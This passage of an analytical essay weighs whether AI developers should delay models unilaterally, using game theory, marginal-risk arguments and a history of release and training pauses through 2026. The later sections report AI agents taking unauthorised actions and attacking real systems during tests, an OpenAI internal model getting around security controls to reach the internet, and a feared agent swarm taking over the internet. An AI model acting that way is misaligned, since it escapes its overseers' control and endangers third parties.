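The clause could still gradually lower standards across the industry. Suppose a company releases a model whose safeguards stop 80% of dangerous requests, and OpenAI responds by cutting its own from 99% to 90%. A third developer with a similar clause could then cite both companies to justify weakening its safeguards. OpenAI's promise not to add meaningfully to the overall risk should limit this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the added risk was meaningful.

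OpenAI may have revised the clause since 2025. Its more recent *Path to Astra* discusses slowing down when protections are insufficient and does not mention competitors.

Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. It described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless every relevant developer adopted them. It wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Unlike OpenAI, it did not set out steps for deciding when a rival's conduct justified a change, so outsiders had less to check.

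### Alexander's order of preference

In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander defends something close to Anthropic's position, but as a strategy for everyone worried about AI. His first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments. If that fails, he wants the companies that take alignment most seriously to agree on a pause among themselves. Pace quotes him accepting that they might not manage to agree.

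A company can pause for longer without losing its lead if its closest rivals pause too. Suppose Company A is one month ahead of Company B and six months ahead of Company C, and only A and B are careful. If A stops alone, B catches up in a month. If A and B stop together, A can wait up to six months before C catches up, and B can wait up to five.

Alexander calls the global pause Plan A and groups the alternatives under Plan C. In Plan C, the careful companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they can, then use their lead to make it safer. They release it "at the last possible moment" before less careful companies overtake them, as quoted in *Contra Scott on SURA*.

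In Mowshowitz's summary of the argument against stopping alone, Plan A, a global pause, needs public alarm, informed politicians and technology for checking that everyone has stopped, while Plan C needs people inside the leading companies who care about alignment. Alexander thinks the pause will probably not happen, and that many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C. On this argument, persuading careful people to leave the race would ruin Plan C to improve the odds of Plan A, which is less likely to happen.

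Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is that Plan A will probably fail, but also that many of the disputed actions would help both plans. The disagreement is therefore partly about scale. A company might still be able to make a model safer after losing ten safety researchers, but not after losing all of them.

Buterin objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Plan C is in practice the same as a more openly domineering plan to win the race, because in both, people who trust themselves speed up so they can act before their rivals. Plan C does differ in requiring the winner to delay release. But outsiders cannot see that difference until a company has won, and by then the company would be hard to stop.

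The "last possible moment" is also hard to find. Suppose a company thinks its rival is three to nine months behind, with every gap in that range equally likely. If it waits six months, the midpoint, the rival has an even chance of releasing first. To be 90% sure of going first, it can wait only 3.6 months, which is 40% less than if it knew the gap was six months.

### A lead pays for caution

Decker gives an economic version of the argument. Companies can reduce the danger by monitoring their models more closely during training or by waiting whenever something looks risky. Both take time and money, which a company can spare only if it is ahead of its competitors and has some market power, meaning it can charge more than its costs without losing its customers.

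Suppose extra monitoring raises a developer's costs by 10%. A developer that earns $140 for every $100 it spends could pay for the monitoring and still make a profit, but one that earns $102 would lose money. Decker argues that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up, and closer competition would push everyone to take more risks.

He thinks AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years, so a pause today would use up the lead before it was needed. Someone who expects the danger within months could accept all his economic arguments and still want to pause now.

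The argument also leaves out that getting the lead can bring dangerous models sooner. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Suppose that without a race, a dangerous model would arrive in 24 months. A careful developer speeds up and builds it in 18, and its rivals speed up in response and build it in 21. If the developer spends its whole three-month lead on safety, it releases the model in month 21, three months earlier than without a race.

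Supporters can answer that researchers may learn more from three months with the dangerous model than from three months preparing for one that does not exist yet. They may be right about some problems, such as finding jailbreaks in a particular model. The lost time would matter more for slow work outside the company, such as replacing a water utility's control systems.

### Would a careful developer use its lead well?

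This case assumes that the developer is more careful than whoever would replace it, and the evidence for that depends on the rival. In CAISI's 2025 jailbreak test, the American models' safeguards held up far better than DeepSeek's. But if Anthropic stopped, OpenAI would gain too, and OpenAI has also shown caution, refusing to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. Anthropic failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its own biological filters. The company is clearly more cautious than some developers, but it is much harder to show that one of them would take the lead if Anthropic paused.

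Amodei answers that a careful leader also leads its rivals to improve, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This gives a careful company a reason to stay near the front. He adds that the effect is weaker, but does not vanish, for a company that is not leading, so his argument does not show that a short delay would end Anthropic's influence.

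The developer must also be willing to use up its lead on safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The limited release of Mythos Preview in April and the November pause support this claim. Neither shows what the company would do if a competitor were about to overtake it with a better model, which is when Plan C calls for the most restraint.

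The November pause also requires little sacrifice, because halting general release leaves most of a technical lead intact. But it does little about loss of control inside the company, one of the dangers that a lead is supposed to give developers time to solve.

Finally, the developer has to recognise when to stop. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the July models had crossed an early warning threshold, and Anthropic's November decision rested on forecasts. The evidence was hard to interpret both times, and a company with a lot to lose by stopping could easily resolve such doubts in favour of continuing for another month.

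### How conditional promises fail

Suppose two developers each promise to hold back their next model if the other has already done so. They keep their promises if both hold back, but also if both release, because neither has to hold back first. The promises therefore don't bring about a joint delay, even though both developers prefer one.

The developers could avoid this by signing a single agreement that takes effect for all of them at once. The Paris climate agreement worked this way, taking effect only after at least 55 countries responsible for 55% of the world's emissions had joined. AI companies could agree that a delay would begin on a fixed date if, say, the four leading developers had signed by then. No company would have to stop while waiting for the others to sign. Anthropic's appendix describes how the company would respond to its competitors but does not include an agreement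 they could sign.

A joint delay can collapse by mistake. Suppose two honest developers check on each other every month, and each check has a 10% chance of wrongly finding that the other has cheated. If one false alarm is enough to end the delay, the delay has an 8% chance of lasting a year. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the chance rises to 79%. Better inspection would therefore help keep honest developers in an agreement, as well as help catch dishonest ones.

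The parties may also disagree about what the promise means. If a rival had promised to wait until Anthropic released a model as strong as Mythos Preview, it could have called April's limited launch a release, while Anthropic could have called it a precaution. Using a withheld model internally would raise the same problem.

Irving doubts that companies will act on evidence this ambiguous. Anthropic concedes part of his point in the appendix, where it expects that it often "will not have enough information" to know which scenario applies. Precise terms would help here, as they would with Irving's own plan. For example, a promise could define release as access for more than a set number of outside users. If an outside body decided whether a rival had complied, the developer could no longer decide for itself that the condition had not been met. Anthropic's current policy leaves that decision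 to Anthropic.

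## When a delay lowers risk although rivals may release

People who disagree about whether a developer should delay on its own often disagree about facts as well as values. They have different expectations about what rivals will do and how much harm a rival's release would cause even if the developer delayed. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps show which of these facts matters.

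### Two games that call for different advice

Two hypothetical developers have similar models, and each can release now or wait until its safeguards are better. The table shows one developer's payoff in each case, in invented units where higher is better. The other developer faces the same payoffs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 3 | 3 |
| It releases while its rival waits | 4 | 2 |
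| Both release | 1 | 1 |
| It waits while its rival releases | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by releasing, whether or not its rival releases. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the rival waits, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival releases. So both release and get 1, although each would get 3 if both waited.

The stag hunt is named for hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma in only one payoff, but with that change a developer that expects its rival to wait prefers to wait too. If p is the chance that the rival waits, waiting is worth 3p and releasing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so the developer should wait if p is above one half. Reassurance can therefore be enough to produce a joint delay. It is never enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because a developer would release even if it were certain that its rival would wait.

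*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. One is trust, which raises p. The other four change the payoffs: a bigger reward when everyone is careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a worse result when nobody is careful.

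The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt only if releasing alone is worth less than waiting together. Customers might make it so by distrusting a company that rushed out a model when a careful rival had held back a similar one. A fine of 2 for any unsafe release would go further, making waiting the better choice whatever the rival did. Even if the rival had released, a developer would get −1 by releasing and 0 by waiting.

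Developers also have more reason to wait if they expect to face the same choice again. Suppose, using the prisoner's dilemma numbers, that a developer gains 1 today by releasing first, but its rival never waits again, so the developer loses 2 in every later round. Waiting is then better if the chance of another round is always more than one in three. Askell and colleagues warn that very fast progress could make the race more like a single round, and that close competitors find cooperation harder because each has more to gain by cheating.

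### Which game are developers playing?

Whether a developer gains by delaying depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be for the developer itself. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, models a race between two sides to build superintelligent AI. If neither side builds it, each gets nothing. A side that builds it alone either wins or causes a disaster that ruins everyone. Building alone stops being attractive once the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss. The race then becomes a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back if the other does. The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

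The threshold is much higher when a disaster only wipes out the winnings. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose safety expect 59 points each. A player who always takes risks against a safe opponent expects 121.6 points if no disaster occurs, and nothing if one does. Against a safe opponent, taking risks therefore has the higher expected score until the chance of disaster reaches 51.5%. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, both players choosing safety and both taking risks are stable outcomes.

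The developer's own loss from an ordinary release may be closer to the second case. If criminals use its model to attack a water company, most of the damage falls on strangers, so a developer that cares only about profit may still be in a prisoner's dilemma. A model that escaped control and killed people everywhere would also harm the developer's staff and owners, which makes a stag hunt more likely.

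Some leaders describe preferences that fit a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and said "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and show that profit alone could produce such preferences. In their theory, when the risk is low, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does, but when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. Hassabis and Amodei gave up nothing by saying this, so their statements are weak evidence of what they would do.

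### A race in which the fastest team wins

The simple table leaves out how careful each developer is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let teams choose this for themselves in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Their theory has four variables:

- **Number of teams (n).**
- **Capability.** Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
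- **Safety.** Each team chooses a level from 0, no precautions, to 1, complete safety.
- **Enmity (e).** At 0, a team does not mind who succeeds. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team.

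A team that cuts safety a little is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Each team cuts safety until the gain from cutting further equals the loss. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure is above 1. The table applies the formulas with μ = 2.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
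|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity increases the danger here, and more teams usually do too. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the danger, because weak teams take the most risks and seldom win against many others. With μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

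*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that fragmentation is dangerous. When more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that risk can rise when developers know each other's progress. A leader that learns a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. One that learns it is far ahead can be more careful, but in the table this does not make up for the extra danger of close races.

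Several of the theory's assumptions don't fit a release decision well. In the theory, the race ends when one team wins, whereas AI companies sell competing models and replace them every few months. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk, but an attacker can choose whichever released model has the weakest safeguards. Extra safety always slows a team down, while a developer that delays only a release can keep improving the model internally. The teams also choose their safety levels once, without seeing the others' choices. The theory can therefore explain why rivalry makes teams less careful, but it cannot show whether one developer's delay would persuade another to wait.

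### What changes when luck and reactions matter

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the theory by adding luck, so the state with the highest score does not always win. This changes the result about information, making it less dangerous for all states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own, unless even a small lead nearly guarantees victory. When luck matters more, learning that a race is not close reduces the danger by more than learning that it is close increases it.

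*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means advancing no faster than safety research.

In one of their examples, safety research moves at half the top speed of development, and the risk of disaster is constant once a firm gets ahead of safety. If that risk is below 0.5 per unit of time, firms cannot sustain pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable. Above 1, racing is no longer stable. A disaster would end the leader's own profits, so the leader would gain by slowing down briefly even against a rival that always raced. If safety research moved at 90% of top speed, the two thresholds would fall to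 0.1 and 0.2.

A developer that slows down alone can also lose fairly little if its rival keeps racing. With a risk of about 0.9, a leader that slowed until its rival caught up, and whose rival then kept racing, would earn 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. That figure is based on invented profits, so it shows only that the loss can be small.

Secrecy makes pacing harder in this theory, because the longer a firm can cheat internally before its rival notices, the bigger the lead it builds. A delayed release is at least easy to observe. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals was dangerous, but the teams in their model could not use that knowledge to reward restraint or punish cheating.

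In the July paper, Fudenberg and Koh also found that when firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can at first delay the moment when any firm stops. Each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped, and faster detection can strengthen that temptation.

### A rule for one release

A developer with a finished model needs a simpler calculation. The following rule is only an illustration and comes from none of these papers. It uses four quantities:

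- **H** is the expected harm avoided if every developer waits.
- **s** is the share of that harm that rivals would cause anyway by releasing.
- **r** is the chance that the developer's delay makes its rivals wait.
- **C** is the cost of the delay, including lost revenue and whatever users would have gained from the model.

If the rivals release anyway, the delay avoids only the developer's own contribution, H(1 − s). If they wait, it avoids all of H. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives (1 − r)H(1 − s) + rH, which simplifies to H(1 − s + rs). The developer should delay when this exceeds C.

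The table uses H = 10 and C = 4, which could be billions of dollars.

| Share rivals would cause anyway (s) | Chance that they follow (r) | Harm avoided | Worth a cost of 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 8 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 4.6 | Yes |

When s is 0.9, the delay breaks even at a one in three chance that rivals follow. When s is 0.2, the developer should delay even if it is sure that no rival will follow.

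Raising r from 0 to 0.4 adds 3.6 to the harm avoided when s is 0.9, but only 0.8 when s is 0.2. Reciprocity therefore matters most when rivals have equivalent models, and little when the developer is well ahead or its model adds a danger that theirs do not. Even if a developer is level with its rivals overall, its model may be the only one that can design a new pathogen, for example, and s is then close to zero for that danger.

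The value of s also changes over time. Suppose a developer delays for 90 days and a rival will release an equivalent model after 60. If the harm is spread evenly over time and the rival's model would do as much of it, s is zero for the first 60 days and 1 for the last 30. The last 30 days of delay then prevent no harm unless the rival can be persuaded to wait, so the developer should reconsider on day 60. A lead may last longer than this example suggests. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical study of races between states, finds that a state that is behind does not use a risky technology until it catches up, provided it is not very capable or the two sides are only moderately hostile.

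A developer can also reduce the expected cost of a delay by ending it early if nobody follows, as Irving proposes. If s is 0.9 and r is 0.2, a full delay avoids an expected harm of 2.8 but costs 4, so it is not worthwhile. Ending the delay a quarter of the way through if no rival has followed lowers the expected cost to 1.6 and the expected harm avoided to 2.2, which makes the delay worthwhile. The break-even value of r falls from one third to one ninth, assuming that costs and harms build up evenly and that any rival that follows does so at once. A developer may therefore have good reason to try a delay even if it doubts its rivals will follow.

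The rule assumes that a delay never makes rivals release sooner. If a competitor would rush out its own model to win customers waiting for the delayed one, the delay could prevent less harm than the rule implies, or even increase harm.

### Putting a number on marginal risk

A developer's marginal risk, H(1 − s), is the harm it adds when its rivals release anyway. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk compared with competitors' models. To justify weaker safeguards by marginal risk, a company has to establish that a rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that copying those safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

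Companies can easily overestimate s. A rival may exaggerate its model's abilities in a press release or keep some of its safeguards secret. In the example, a company that believes s is 0.9 when it is 0.5 expects a delay to avoid 1 when it would avoid 5, so it would release a model it should have held back.

The right value also depends on the type of harm. A terrorist needs only one capable model, so a second adds little risk if the first has no working safeguards. Accidents tend to increase with the number of users. If two companies' chatbots give equally bad medical advice, withdrawing one prevents some of the harm unless its customers switch to the other. Williams and colleagues add that two models with slightly different strengths can be more dangerous together than either is alone.

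Even correct estimates of marginal risk can mislead when several companies make them. The blog post *Marginal Risk Is BS* calls the concept an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. A commenter replied with an example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever builds it first has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The chance of catastrophe is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.28% with three.

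Each of the three developers can therefore truthfully say that it adds only 2.88 percentage points of risk, and these contributions add up to less than a tenth of the total. Under the rule, s is about 0.97 for each developer, so each has little reason to stop alone, although stopping together would remove all of the risk. The commenter similarly concluded that this calculation ignores the possibility of coordination.

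Small increases in risk also add up, though each may look acceptable by itself. Suppose the yearly risk of some attack was 1% before modern AI, and ten companies each release a model that adds 0.2 percentage points. The tenth model adds only 0.2 points to the risk that existed after the ninth, but the total risk has tripled to 3%. A developer that compares its model only with those already available can miss this total increase. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

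The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others continue with weaker safeguards. A company could report both figures, using the fixed-baseline figure to show how dangerous the situation has become and the marginal figure to estimate what its own delay would change.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts only consequences, so it would let a developer release almost anything that its rivals were certain to release. Someone who shares Parfit's view of the two gunmen could reject that conclusion even if all the estimates were correct.

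It also treats each release as a separate event, although one decision can set a precedent for the next. Clauses like OpenAI's could lower standards gradually. Williams and colleagues also warn that standards could fall suddenly if many companies weaken their safeguards in response to a single careless release. A delay can set a precedent too, by making the next delay easier for investors and staff to accept.

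The most difficult omission is the effect of a lost lead on later decisions. Suppose the developer's next model will be far more dangerous, with H = 50. If the developer is still ahead by then, s will be 0.2 and a delay will avoid 40 even if nobody follows. If it has lost its lead, s will be 0.9 and the same delay will avoid only 5. The difference of 35 far exceeds anything at stake in the current release, so even a small chance of losing the lead could outweigh the benefit of delaying now.

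That argument works only if delaying today would use up the developer's lead, and if the developer would otherwise use that lead to delay the more dangerous model.

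## Whether rivals have followed when a developer held back

The value of a delay can depend heavily on *r*, the chance that it makes rivals wait, and the only direct evidence on *r* comes from a handful of cases since 2019. It is hard to show that a rival followed, because the rival must have known about the delay, had a similar model to hold back, and held it back for longer than it had planned. Companies seldom publish their plans, so outsiders usually have to guess whether the last condition was met.

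| Developer and model | What it held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 | The full-size model | Nearly 9 months, to November 2019 | Fake news, impersonation and spam |
| Anthropic, first Claude | Public access | About a year, to March 2023 | Safety research first, and reluctance to speed up AI progress |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Launch | About 7 months, to March 2023 | Safety research and testing |
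| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | General access | 9 weeks, until a similar model with safeguards came out in June 2026 | Hacking ability |
| OpenAI, Astra and later models | Some training and parts of Astra's release | 2 weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability |
| Anthropic, unreleased Claude models | Riskier training and some hacking tests | Several weeks in summer 2026 | Unauthorised actions during tests |
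| Anthropic, next Claude model | Pretraining | At least 6 weeks, to January 2027 | Security of the weights, and alignment |

### GPT-2, the first Claude and GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019 but published only a small version. It called the decision an experiment and released larger versions in May and August before publishing the full model in November.

OpenAI reported in its six-month follow-up that Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had followed its example and explicitly adopted staged releases. The best evidence that OpenAI's caution influenced others is the case of Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, who announced in June that he had copied GPT-2 and would publish the result. He decided not to after talking to OpenAI and others, and explained in an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, that he did not want to undermine a norm of caution. His copy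 turned out to be weaker than the original, so he gave up little by withholding it.

The restraint did not last. Two days after OpenAI's follow-up, two researchers from Brown University published a full-size copy. Salesforce released a slightly larger text generator in September. When a model can be downloaded, one group that refuses to wait is enough to end the delay for everyone. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but that does not show whether the delay had prevented any.

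Anthropic ended its first delay because rivals did not wait. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Anthropic began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. By the earlier rule, holding Claude back now achieved less because rivals would cause a larger share of the harm anyway.

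There is no sign that OpenAI knew of Anthropic's decision and weighed it before launching ChatGPT. Even though nobody followed its example, Anthropic may have delayed the rush into chatbots by several months, if a public Claude would have set off the same rush that ChatGPT did. Nobody can check this, because it depends on how the public would have received Claude had it launched then.

OpenAI had a stronger model than ChatGPT ready throughout this period. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and launched on March 14, 2023, although Microsoft had been using an early version in Bing since February. Rivals could hardly have matched this delay, because OpenAI had not announced the model. ChatGPT's success was also already pushing them to hurry.

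The GPT-4 system card contains a rare attempt to predict how a delay would affect competitors. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the timing and publicity of the launch might affect "acceleration risk", the danger that a release speeds up the race and lowers safety standards. They predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce this risk. OpenAI did not wait. The forecast covered the general pace of the race, not whether any particular company would have postponed a model.

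### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. According to the system card, Anthropic limited access to chosen partners largely because of the model's hacking skills, though the company's scaling policy did not require the restriction. The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity.

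In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction, noting that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Each flaw that a partner fixed before attackers had a similar model was a benefit of the delay, whether or not other developers waited.

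The restriction on general access to this class of model lasted 63 days, until Anthropic released Fable 5 with extra safeguards on June 9.

By then OpenAI was close behind. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compared the two companies' models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same rate at which Mythos Preview had first completed it. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 and was the only model to complete the institute's second simulated attack. The institute also tested the models on its six longest single tasks, which would take an expert eight hours or more. With a limit on how much text each model could process, Mythos Preview solved all six and GPT-5.5 solved five.

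GPT-5.5 was available by June, when Anthropic cited it in arguing against the stop on Fable 5. So a rival matched the first version of Mythos Preview on at least one demanding test within about two months, though Anthropic stayed ahead on harder ones. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without waiting for Anthropic to release something similar.

OpenAI did restrict later models. It limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, and Altman disliked doing so. Its restrictions on Astra are more likely to have been modelled on Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) reported that the small group that first got access to Astra's full hacking abilities included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic had chosen similar partners for Mythos Preview five months earlier.

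Even in this case, it is uncertain how much Anthropic influenced OpenAI. OpenAI says it first treated a model as High for hacking in February, two months before Anthropic's announcement, and had strengthened its safeguards with each launch since. Its own rules also required stronger protections for a Critical model. Anthropic may have shown OpenAI that a tiered release could work commercially, but OpenAI had other reasons to build one. OpenAI also launched Astra for ordinary users at the same time, so it copied Anthropic's way of limiting access more than its delay.

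### The pauses of summer 2026

On August 7, OpenAI slowed work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models over hacking concerns. Eleven days later, the company revealed a two-week training pause.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models consumed. The reasons it gives are the Hugging Face break-in, the early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in OpenAI's own research. It names no competitor. Fortune (2026) added that OpenAI's framework had already committed the company to pausing development once a model reached the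 Critical level. This was close to the kind of unconditional promise that Anthropic had given up in February.

Anthropic disclosed its own pause on September 1. It had stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Most of that training had resumed, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

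Two leading rivals had therefore slowed down in the same summer, but Anthropic said it acted because of incidents involving its own models. It had reported those incidents in late July, before OpenAI announced anything about slowing Astra. Both companies had found their agents attacking real systems during tests, which is enough to explain both pauses without reciprocity. OpenAI's openness may have encouraged Anthropic to disclose its pause, but that is a smaller effect than causing the pause itself.

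The employees' open letter of July could have influenced both pauses. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed it, and both companies endorsed it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who asked whether the pauses were a success for the letter. The commentator also wished that companies would slow down *before* losing control of a model next time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

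### "Dario is right"

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might be able to take over much of the internet.

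He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Now he believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, but he said that pacing did not mean halting training. The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. A joint slowdown would need other companies to take part, and some forms of coordination would need the government's help to be legal.

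The replies came within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI was formerly xAI, wrote "Dario is right", though he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the essay's direction was right but its details needed work.

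Amodei's essay was not the only reason for OpenAI's response. A day earlier, Altman had told his staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to a Bloomberg report reposted in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Cawley's *'No one is prepared for the consequences'* (2026) reported Pachocki's support for a slowdown the same day. OpenAI's leaders were therefore already moving toward a slowdown before they could have read the published essay.

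What the companies did next varied more than what they said:

- **Anthropic** brought in embedded evaluators, as it had promised. It also kept introducing models, including Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.
- **OpenAI** delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Late that month it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.
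- **Google and SpaceXAI** do not appear to have announced any delay of their own by early December.

OpenAI made a sacrifice in both decisions, but each has an explanation unrelated to the essay. One followed a security failure, and the other came after a model fell short of the company's own standard. The evidence that OpenAI was reciprocating would be stronger if it had held back a model that passed its tests, or had promised to wait for as long as Anthropic did.

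Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Postponing a share sale could cost a company a great deal, but it does not delay the release of a model. In a fuller statement, which Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation.

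Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he says neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. This would explain why agreeing in public was so easy, since a chief executive can endorse a joint slowdown without giving anything up while waiting for someone else to arrange it.

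### Anthropic postpones its next model

Anthropic did hold back by itself on November 30, when Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Some press reports called this a pause in releasing models, including Eadicicco's and the opening of *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). But the passage of the essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) is about training, so the delay loses Anthropic more of its technical lead than a pause in releases would.

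Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects from teams that make models more capable (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Its existing models stayed on sale. This looks a lot like the early steps of Irving's plan for a pause, though Anthropic did not stop all its work on capabilities.

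The size of this sacrifice depends on what one measures. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up almost half of it. Lifland measures how much time the world gains, and estimates that such a delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both figures could be right if most of Anthropic's progress now comes from research that continues during the delay, but then Anthropic would also lose less than six weeks of its lead.

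Within hours, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay that proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, but OpenAI did not announce a matching delay with it. No other rival appears to have announced one in the days since, but it is too soon to count this as a refusal. A competitor planning to start a training run in February could still postpone it, and outsiders might not learn of the postponement for months.

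OpenAI's delay may also have influenced Anthropic's. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that OpenAI had already lost about as much time to its safety problems that autumn, and that Chinese developers seemed to be falling behind. If so, Anthropic could slow down in November with less risk of losing its place, even though neither company had set out to reciprocate. In his quoted explanation, Amodei mentions the closeness of the race but not a response to OpenAI.

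### Why safeguards spread more easily than delays

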